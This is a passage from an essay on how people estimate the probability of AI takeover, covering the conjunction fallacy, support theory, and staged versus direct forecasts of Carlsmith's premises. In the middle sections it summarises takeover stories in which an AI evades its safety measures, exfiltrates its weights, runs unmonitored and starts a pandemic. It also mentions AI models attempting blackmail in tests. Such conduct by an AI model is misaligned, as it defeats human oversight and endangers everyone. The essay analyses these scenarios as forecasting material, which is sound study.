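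Tversky and Kahneman regard the conjunction fallacy as an extreme symptom of this more general tendency, and they cite other studies in which people gave "A and B" a higher probability than the chain rule allows. A forecaster could therefore answer the Linda problem correctly and still give a direct estimate of takeover that is much too high. If takeover needs six stages and each has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is about 12%. A forecaster who starts from 70% and adjusts only three quarters of the way to the correct answer will say 26%. Her estimate doesn't look wrong, because it is lower than the probability of any stage.

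Unlike Bar-Hillel's draws, the stages of a takeover are probably not independent. In the earlier example with two kinds of world, a person who started from the 50% chance of a single stage and lowered it only to 30% would have been almost exactly right about the chance of all five happening. So staying too close to the probability of a single stage can make up for ignoring what the stages have in common, but only by luck.

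The error also reverses when takeover could happen in many ways. With the ten independent routes from the earlier example, someone who starts from the 5% chance of a single route will probably stop well short of the correct 40%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios leads people to favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan that fails. A forecaster may therefore overrate takeover when imagining an AI carrying out one long plot, and underrate it when thinking of it as any of ten separate failures of human control.

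## Detailed takeover stories and judged likelihood

Suppose a woman gives AI takeover a 10% chance, then reads a detailed story about one and raises her estimate to 25%. She gives a 1% chance that everything will happen exactly as in the story. She hasn't committed the conjunction fallacy, because she considers the story less likely than takeover in general. Her estimate for takeover may have risen because she learned of a possibility she had overlooked, or only because she now finds takeover easier to picture.

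### How a story can raise an estimate

Imagining an event may alone make it seem more likely. Earlier studies found that people who explain how something could happen judge it more likely, apparently because they have worked out what might cause it. Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) tested whether imagining the event has the same effect. In the first experiment, with 97 undergraduates, some imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. This gave them no new information about the candidates, but according to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, imagining an outcome made people judge it more likely in both of Carroll's experiments.

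A story also connects its events, so that each seems to follow from the last. In *Inside and outside probability judgment*, Lagnado and Sloman describe mental simulation, in which people imagine starting conditions, run events forward, and judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they reach it. This is probably one reason plans run late. Students near the end of a one-year thesis finished on average 22 days later than they had predicted. They could picture the steps to a finished thesis more easily than all the ways to get stuck.

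People also lose track of their doubts between steps. Lagnado and Sloman give the example of a horse called Water Boy, who does well in the rain. A bettor sees dark clouds, decides that it will probably rain, and then bets as though it certainly will. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and Water Boy has a 60% chance of winning if it rains and 10% if it doesn't. His overall chance is 45%, but the bettor says 60%. The error grows with more steps. If a plot has three necessary steps with a 70% chance each, a reader who treats the first two as settled when she reaches the third will put the plot's chance at 70% instead of 34%.

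The order in which events are told also affects people's judgments. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that mock jurors were more likely to convict a defendant when they heard the evidence in chronological order than when they heard it in random order.

Finally, a reader who is following one plot isn't thinking about other futures. Michael Dougherty and colleagues asked people to read about situations such as the events leading up to a firefighter's death, estimate a probability, and list the thoughts they had along the way. Those who considered a single chain of events gave higher estimates than those who considered several. Some may have stopped at one chain because the answer already seemed obvious, so the result doesn't prove that the narrow focus raised their estimates. But Lagnado and Sloman cite other studies in which people lowered their estimate for an outcome after imagining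 several causes of a different outcome.

### Support theory

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a general account of why descriptions matter. In this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A person judges a hypothesis H against an alternative A by comparing the support for each, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to her:

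Judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Unpacking a hypothesis H, which means naming particular ways it could happen, tends to increase its support, s(H). It can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make them pay more attention to ones they already knew about.

Suppose takeover has a support of 1 in a reader's mind and all other futures together have 9, so she gives takeover a 10% chance. She then reads a book that describes three kinds of takeover, and the support for takeover rises to 2. Her estimate becomes 2/11, or about 18%. If she then read equally detailed accounts of the other futures and their support doubled to 18, her estimate would return to 10%.

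Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They told the doctors about a young woman with pain on the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctors with the short list gave an average of 50% to "none of the above". Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

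Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found the same effect in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that list the ways a system can fail. They asked experienced car mechanics why a car might not start. When the diagram named some causes other than the battery, fuel system and engine, the total probability the mechanics gave to such causes doubled from 22% to 44%. The mechanics surely knew about starter motors and ignition faults, but they gave them too little weight when the diagram left them out.

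These two studies don't show whether the higher or the lower figure was closer to the truth. Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues gives a better idea. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each physician about only one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
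| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The patient can have only one of these outcomes, so the estimates should add up to 100%. The physicians must have known that a patient who survives this year might die in five years' time, but they gave more weight to the period they were asked about. All four averages were higher than the rates in the medical literature.

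The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Of 149 medical students in Toronto, half estimated the chance that this patient would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So asking somebody "Will AI take over?" needn't inflate her estimate. It may be inflated when she compares a detailed account of takeover with all the other possible outcomes, which nobody has described to her.

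### Details that lower an estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students about people such as Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets. Others estimated the same for "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions describe the same event, because a child who hates any type of pet fits each one.

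Averaged over all the questions, the students' estimate was 56.2 out of 100 when they saw no example, 57.3 when they saw a typical one, like the tarantulas, and 44.6 when they saw an unlikely one, like the horses. The researchers think that people already have typical examples in mind, so naming one changes little, while an unlikely example makes the whole category seem less probable. Merely reminding people of the unlikely example had no such effect. The average was 55.0 when students studied a list of words that included it and then answered the plain question.

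Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that unpacking an event into typical examples made no difference to its estimated probability, while unpacking it into atypical ones lowered the estimate. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". This contradicts support theory's claim that unpacking can't reduce support.

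The variety of the examples also affects estimates. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report four experiments with 1,115 people, who tended to give higher estimates when the examples were varied than when they were similar. In one question, participants estimated the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to a European city next month, and the examples were either varied (Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki) or similar (Warsaw, Budapest and Prague).

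Detail can also make an event seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that a more detailed description often had this effect, especially if people would have thought of the details anyway. They argue that people treat a complicated description, which is harder to take in, as a sign that the event is improbable.

A takeover story could therefore lower a reader's estimate. Someone who imagines AI gaining power gradually, as companies and governments hand over more decisions, might put the probability of takeover at 20%. If she then reads about an AI that builds microscopic self-replicating factories, she may find the idea silly and lower her estimate to 10%, although she has no new reason to doubt the gradual route.

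### The story of Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. Three chapters tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable. It gets around its safety measures, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It then gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, and eventually becomes a true superintelligence that covers the Earth with power plants.

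Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, enjoyed the story but objected that Sable clears one obstacle after another when success at each is far from guaranteed. He points out that every obstacle is also a place where people could stop a real AI, for example by guarding model weights or laboratories better. He also finds several of the story's assumptions implausible:

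- Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but its developers do no real safety testing.
- The world has no meaningful AI regulation.
- Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks and blame human hackers.
- The plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects that an AI started it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses stories in place of evidence throughout. In the chapter arguing that AI will have alien goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary chatbot, and they find almost no research supporting the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares list real incidents in an online supplement, such as AI models that tried blackmail in tests, but Barnett and colleagues think these look more like human failings than alien ones. The three critics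 have a stake in the argument, since they are defending their own AI company against people who say its work will destroy the world, but this doesn't make their word counts wrong.

In her September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier thinks the argument depends partly on the story's details. She says that "details matter" because slightly different takeover stories call for different research and policies. Her main example is fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from below human ability to far above it. She says Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend fast takeoff, though it plays a large part in Sable's story and supports the claim that humanity gets only one attempt at making superintelligence safe. She argues that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review by denying that his arguments depend on fast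 takeoff.

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher and novelist, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until well after humanity has lost power, to show that their argument doesn't need an explosive rise in intelligence. He also quotes a passage in which they say they could have written about thousands of AIs waiting for the right day to act. They add that the details could vary in many ways, but that the outcome would be the same once people had let events like these get under way.

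Harms thinks humanity gets only one attempt with superintelligence, however gradual progress is. He compares it to a newly discovered asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but they would have only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because a miss would kill everyone. Harms agrees that slow progress would help by letting people practise on weaker AI, but he doesn't count that practice as another attempt with superintelligence.

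This is a good answer to the charge that the plot needs an intelligence explosion. It doesn't fully answer Collier, because practice on weaker systems could make the one real attempt much more likely to succeed. How much it helps depends on how similar those systems are to the dangerous one. A fast takeoff would leave less time to practise and could make the last step bigger. Suppose a reader gives takeover a 50% chance if takeoff is fast and 5% if it isn't. Her total is 27.5% if she gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance, and 9.5% if she gives it a 10% chance. On those numbers, fast takeoff is a premise of the argument and needs its own defence. On Harms's view, the two conditional figures would be much closer together, and the speed of takeoff would matter far less.

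### This story, or any story like it

Suppose a traveller predicts that fog will delay her flight tomorrow, that the airline will reroute her through Frankfurt, and that she will get home at midnight without her suitcase. Her chance of getting home late might be 20%, but the chance of it happening in exactly this way is tiny. A friend who says it won't be foggy may be right, but that tells her little about whether she will be late, because flights are delayed for many other reasons.

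If a takeover story contains ten details, and each has a 30% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is about 6 in a million. An accurate account of how the First World War would begin, written in 1910, would have seemed just as improbable. So the tiny probability of Sable's exact story is not an argument against takeover.

Yudkowsky warned about such details in a 2007 essay, *Burdensome Details*. He imagines somebody describing a slide into a war fought with nanotechnology, in which China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement, and asks how this person knows it will be China. Every added detail is a burden on the story, he says, so we should ask separately what reason we have to believe each one. If someone asked him how he knows that an AI would start a pandemic, he could answer that he doesn't, and that the plot needed some method.

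That answer is fair as long as readers also treat the pandemic as an example. Suppose a reader puts the probability of takeover at 30%, with a third of that coming from scenarios in which AIs use engineered pandemics. Kraus then convinces her that good laboratory security would block this route completely. If the AIs would have succeeded some other way in half of those scenarios, her estimate should fall by only 5 points, to 25%.

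But Yudkowsky and Soares can't use the story to show that other routes also end in disaster, because one route shows only that disaster is possible. The claim that nearly all routes do has to rest on the book's general arguments, such as those about the goals that AI systems develop in training. Someone who doubts those arguments shouldn't become much more confident because Sable wins.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others, is a more detailed scenario that describes many events month by month. AI companies use AI to speed up their own research while the United States and China compete. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills humanity. In the other, the leading American developers slow down and people keep control. Collier points out that even here several AIs gradually become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which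 she thinks would give people plenty of opportunities to catch them. Harms replies that people in the scenario do have warnings but fail to stop in time, and that the competition makes things worse. He finds the slowdown ending unrealistic.

An advantage of dated predictions is that other people can check them. When members of the team graded the predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. This is useful evidence about the pace of AI development, but weak evidence about the takeover ending. The two endings share the same events until late 2027, so nothing that happened in 2025 can make one more likely relative to the other. The early predictions may help readers judge how far to trust the forecasters, but not much if sceptics expected similar progress.

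### What a story can correct

People can also underestimate how likely an event is because they can't think how it would happen. In 2018, a person might have put the chance that most of the world's schools would close within two years at one in a million. She would rightly have raised her estimate if a friend had described a new respiratory virus spreading by air travel. A concrete story might likewise have helped the superforecasters who reportedly couldn't imagine how AI would come to attempt something like a nuclear war. But it could just as easily have made a far-fetched idea feel familiar.

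One way to tell whether a detailed story justifies a higher estimate of the chance of takeover is to ask what the reader learned from it. If she had wrongly assumed that an AI couldn't copy itself to a computer its developers don't control, learning that it could is a reason to raise her estimate. She shouldn't raise it just because she can now picture a takeover more easily. The same question might have helped the forecasters who judged the chance of a diplomatic break in the Poland experiment.

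We know less about how stories of AI catastrophe affect people. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms. But a headline is very different from three chapters about Sable, so we can't infer from these experiments how many points those chapters would add to a reader's probability of takeover. Researchers could test this by giving one group the book's argument with the story and another group the argument alone, and asking both for their estimates before and after reading.

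Until someone does this, the best advice comes from Redelmeier and colleagues, who tell doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A reader of Sable's story could spend just as much time imagining how developers catch such an AI early, how governments restrict it, or how it turns out to be harmless.

However, considering more stories can lead people to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported this result in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), after he had political experts work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas. They were usually the better forecasters, but they could also see how almost any scenario might come true.

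A forecaster can at least make her probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose she considers four futures separately and gives 30% to AI takeover, 60% to people keeping control of advanced AI, 40% to AI progress stalling and 30% to a small group using AI to seize power. If exactly one of these futures must happen, her probabilities are too high, because they total 160%. Scaling them all down in proportion lowers takeover to about 19%.

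Even that figure depends on which futures she chose to describe. The researchers had told the Stanford doctors that their probabilities had to add up to 100%, but a longer list of diagnoses still halved their estimate for gastroenteritis.

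## Carlsmith's premises put to different people in different forms

If the critics are right, people who multiply the probabilities of stages should give lower estimates of takeover than people who answer a single question about it. A controlled test would randomly assign forecasters to the two methods and keep the event and deadline the same. The available evidence is less controlled and comes from several dozen people who have estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises or closely related questions, some of whom answered in more than one form.

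### Three stages and six

In his shorter list, Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to the systems being possible by 2070, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six premises, but he says he tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also doubted that the exercise did much to reduce bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. His positively worded versions can't test his answer either, because they restate the same numbers.

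The shorter list's total should be at least as high as the longer one's, but its last number brings it down. On the longer list, the last three premises have a 24.7% chance of all holding if the first three do, but he wrote 20% for the corresponding stage on the shorter list. If he had written 25%, the total would have been 5.7%.

His range of 1% to 40% shows how sensitive a product of six probabilities is. His central estimates have a geometric mean of 61%. Six stages at 46% would give 1%, and six at 86% would give 40%. Someone with a middling view of every premise can therefore change the total a lot by being slightly more or less optimistic throughout.

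Carlsmith didn't explain which premises had changed when he raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022, but his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* may contain a clue. He had been thinking about changing premise 5, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where it disempowers everyone may overlap more than he had allowed. That change would correct for a shared cause, as the critics wanted. If he changed nothing else, premise 5 would have to rise from 40% to 78% for the product to reach 10%.

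Soares's estimates are a more useful test, because he predicted before trying the longer list of premises that it would lower his answer. He had given the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick numbers for the longer list were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He thinks the real figure is higher than both, partly because of routes that Carlsmith's premises don't cover and partly because he expects his conditional probabilities would rise if he thought about them for longer.

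Soares's estimate fell by about a tenth when he doubled the number of stages, and some of that may be rounding. He worked to the nearest 5%, so when he split a 95% stage in two, he had to give each half 95% or 100% instead of 97.5%. Soares's 1 in 2^n rule predicts an eightfold fall, and neither his estimate nor Carlsmith's fell by anything close to that. However, Soares was trying not to hedge, and Carlsmith was trying to keep his totals close to each other.

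Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates differ from each other much more than either man's estimates differ between lists. On the three-premise list, Soares's estimates are 1.3, 2.7 and 4.8 times Carlsmith's. They differ most on whether unsafe systems, once deployed, go on to defeat humanity, largely because they disagree about warning shots.

Soares thinks few AI systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so a large warning probably won't come first. If one did, he would expect governments to waste it. He calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and bet that it wouldn't even lead to a worldwide end to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed out that the public reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He can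 imagine an AI killing 50 million people before anyone stops it, after which countries ban the research and threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change minds, but thinks an AI is unlikely to fall within so narrow a range of capability. Their disagreement doesn't depend on how many stages the estimate has.

### Twelve reviewers

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own estimates. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), with a median of about 3%.

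The other eleven worked from the six-premise list, though two left a premise blank, so the number of stages can't explain the disagreement among them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, got 0.4%, while the numbers from Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, multiply to 44%. They disagree most about the difficulty of making the systems safe, where Garfinkel gives 15% and Kokotajlo 75%. They nearly agree on incentives, at 80% and 90%. Their estimates differ by an average factor of 2.2 per premise, which compounds to more than 100 over six premises.

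These totals can also be used to check the 1 in 2^n rule, which predicts about 1.6% for six stages. The median of the eleven is close to that, at 2%, but only two are within a factor of two of 1.6%, and neither of those comes from giving every premise about 50%. One person gave 10% to the first premise and 95% to the fourth, and the other gave them 90% and 10%. Hedging may have lowered some of the individual totals, but it didn't bring the eleven close together.

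Reviewers could state an overall probability that differed from the product of their premise probabilities. Of the ten who gave enough numbers to check, nine gave an overall figure equal or very close to the product. They probably multiplied, in which case their overall figures aren't direct estimates. The exception is Kokotajlo, whose overall figure was 65%, 21 points above his product. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, but he also argued that a forecaster should defer at least a little to pessimists, so the gap may not all be a correction for that fallacy.

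### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them answered separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could make final changes in May 2023. The table gives the median answer for each premise at both dates.

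| Premise | Carlsmith | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
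| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six numbers | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the rest. Carlsmith considers premise 6 largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Without premise 6, the May medians give a 0.5% chance of takeover by 2070, about a tenth of the 5.4% that Carlsmith's own estimates give.

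Comparing the last two rows as staged and direct estimates means little, because the product of the medians isn't the median of the products. If the comparison were sound, staging would have tripled the estimate in September and cut it to a fifth in May. Suppose three friends estimate the chance that a café is open and the chance that, if so, it has a free table. One says 80% and 10%, another says 10% and 80%, and the third says 80% and 80%. The median answer to each question is 80%, which multiplies to 64%, though two of the three friends put the chance of getting a table at 8%. If the third friend says 10% and 10% instead, the medians multiply to 1%, and the median of the friends' own products is still 8%.

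It is better to compare each person's overall figure with the product of the probabilities that person gave the premises. In September, 17 of the 21 superforecasters gave a single clear number for each premise and for the overall figure. For 13 of them, the overall figure matches the product apart from rounding. This table shows the other four.

| Superforecaster | Product of own premises | Overall probability stated |
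|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave a higher overall figure, as the critics would predict, but four people are too few to show a tendency. The forecaster in the first row, oddly, gave 7%, 5% and 6% to the last three premises and 5% to the whole argument. This forecaster may have estimated each event's probability as seen from today, forgetting to assume that the earlier premises were true. If so, this is a severe case of the first fault on Arbital's list, and it made the product about 700 times lower than the forecaster's overall view. The forecaster declined to publish the written review, so the reasoning isn't public.

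Good Judgment also explained the multiple-stage fallacy in its survey and asked respondents whether multiplying the probabilities had given a significantly higher or lower answer than a direct estimate would. This was a sensible question, but someone who has just calculated a product of 0.3% is unlikely to set that number aside when estimating directly.

A separate question, which did not use the premises, asked for the chance that loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. The May median was 6%. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and multiplying the two gives 2.4%. That is more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's argument and over ten times the 0.2% from the medians.

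However, the deadlines are 130 years apart. Suppose AGI arrives in 2050 and the 6% risk is spread evenly over the next 150 years. Only about 0.8% would fall before 2070, and multiplying that by the 40% chance they gave AGI by 2070 yields 0.3%, close to the product of the medians. If half of the risk came before 2070, the result would be 1.2%, close to the overall probability they stated. The definitions also differ, and the same people gave Carlsmith's systems an 80% chance by 2070, twice what they gave AGI. Whether the direct and staged answers agree depends on when the danger is assumed to fall, so this comparison doesn't show that staging lowered the estimates.

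Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did.

### Groups that gave one number

Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped found, also discussed Carlsmith's report section by section, and most of its members had at least read or skimmed it. In 2022 Lifland asked eleven of them directly for the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. He dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gave 25%.

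Staging may not explain the whole gap between this and the superforecasters' 0.5%, because the two groups also disagreed when they didn't have to multiply stages. On similar questions about the chance of existential catastrophe from AI if people develop AGI by 2070, Samotsvety's combined answer was 38% and the superforecasters' was 6%. Samotsvety's question covered every kind of AI catastrophe, including misuse, which may explain part of the difference.

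Recruitment may explain more of it. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections and has closer ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The five members who hadn't been heavily involved in that movement before joining gave 23%.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied a similar split by bringing together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would change each other's minds. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their forecasts.

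The groups' initial estimates for the whole outcome differed by a factor of 250, and they made them without working from Carlsmith's list. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Differing expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found that would have an answer by 2030 could be expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

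Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics gave these outcomes a 30% chance over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave them 40%.

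The Institute found that the two groups based their forecasts on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. It was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

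That last difference complicates any comparison between staged and direct estimates, because people can commit the multiple-stage fallacy even when asked for a single number. A sceptic who reads a six-step argument, thinks that each step might fail, and writes down 0.1% has reasoned much like someone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If she underrates the later steps because she hasn't really supposed the earlier ones true, her direct estimate is too low for the same reason a staged one would be.

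Commenters on the Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret the sceptics' distrust. One said the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look like special pleading. Another thought the concerned group had to rely on long arguments, because sceptics can point to a historical record without any such catastrophe, while people who expect a break with the past have to explain how it would happen. A third noticed that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with "non-extinction requires many things to go right", and that the sceptics' summary of that position omitted this. The concerned participants treated survival as the conjunction, as Soares recommends, and the sceptics may have missed how much of the disagreement depended on that.

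### What a higher direct answer means

People who gave both a direct and a staged estimate usually gave a somewhat higher direct one. The direct figure was 1.2 to 1.3 times the staged figure in the survey behind *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, and 1.5 times for Kokotajlo. If staging typically halved an estimate, correcting for it would raise Carlsmith's 5% to 10% and the superforecasters' 1% to 2%. Those are important changes, but Soares's estimate would still be at least 77%. Staging could therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement between people, unless they hid a much larger effect by adjusting one answer to fit the other.

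These comparisons also can't show which answer is wrong, because nobody can calculate the true chance of takeover the way Bar-Hillel could calculate the chance of drawing seven red marbles. Suppose a forecaster's six stages multiply to 10% and her direct estimate is 20%. Her staged estimate may be too low because she hedged, or her direct estimate may be too high because she had a vivid story in mind. Both might be right if half of the risk comes from routes that the stages don't cover.

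If the forecaster rechecks each stage, every one might look right to her even if the total should be twice as high. Raising each stage by about 12% of its value, for example from 60% to 67%, would double the product, and few people can tell from introspection whether they believe 60% or 67%.

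## The dispute over a five-stage estimate of 2.6 per cent

A critic who can see the reasons behind each number in a staged estimate may find errors that the forecaster misses when rechecking it. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, drew such a critic with *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He rejects their near-certainty of disaster and gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He reaches this figure by listing five ways to avoid disaster and giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

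| Way to avoid disaster | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Chance that all so far have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Ordinary training makes them safe ("alignment by default") | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 3. Researchers find better methods that make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4. An AI has a near miss, and people shut it down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
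| 5. AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Disaster happens only if all five fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Unlike Carlsmith's 5%, this estimate has no deadline, and it excludes catastrophes that people cause using AI, which Bentham's Bulldog puts at about 8%. He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring, and guesses that it is about the risk of dying in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before.

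He originally put the probability of the last failure at 70%. He raised it to 80% after learning that a personal computer, not only a data centre, might soon be able to run an advanced model. This raised his overall estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%.

### His defence

Bentham's Bulldog expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy and responded in a footnote. He agrees that people can make almost anything look improbable with enough stages and some false modesty, but says he explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. Trump would very likely have passed the rest of Silver's stages if he had passed the first three. But in Bentham's Bulldog's view, a misaligned AI that has set off no alarms still isn't guaranteed to kill everyone, so the later probabilities shouldn't be close to 100%.

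He adds that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply the probabilities of all the claims an argument depends on. Bar-Hillel's bets on marbles support this point, though they can't show which mistake he made.

He also argues against the book by multiplying probabilities. Even if each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is only 59%. A commenter asked why he combined the 90% figures as if they were independent. If each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed, as he intends, 59% is correct. If each is instead the chance that a safeguard fails regardless of what happens to the others, the chance that all five fail could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Either way, someone who is nearly certain of disaster would reject the 90% figures. They would need about 99% at each stage to reach 95% overall, and would have to justify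 those figures from what they know about AI.

### The outside view at each stage

Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, replied at length in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but says that calling a number conditional doesn't ensure that the forecaster has updated enough. He argues that the estimate has all three faults that Yudkowsky described: too little updating, missing routes and a bias towards middling probabilities.

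The third accusation is mostly wrong. Hedging pulls numbers towards 50%, so it would have raised the three failure chances that are below 50% and lowered only the 90% and the 80%. Even if those two should both have been 100%, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 3.6%.

Harms's criticism applies better to a remark by Bentham's Bulldog about the "outside view", which here means judging each stage by general considerations, such as how much informed people disagree, instead of by its details. Bentham's Bulldog respects several people who give much higher estimates, including Toby Ord (about 10%), Carl Shulman (20%) and Lifland (about a third). He says this pushes his estimate upwards, but that if he takes the outside view on each step, he is uncertain about many of them and still ends up with a total near his own. Someone who put all five steps at 50% would get 1 in 32, or 3.1%.

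To show what is wrong with this, Harms splits the next century into years. To survive 100 years of superintelligence, humanity has to survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. A forecaster who knows nothing about 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable outside-view estimate of humanity's chance of surviving that year. If she uses 99% for every year, her estimates give humanity a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 63% chance of dying out.

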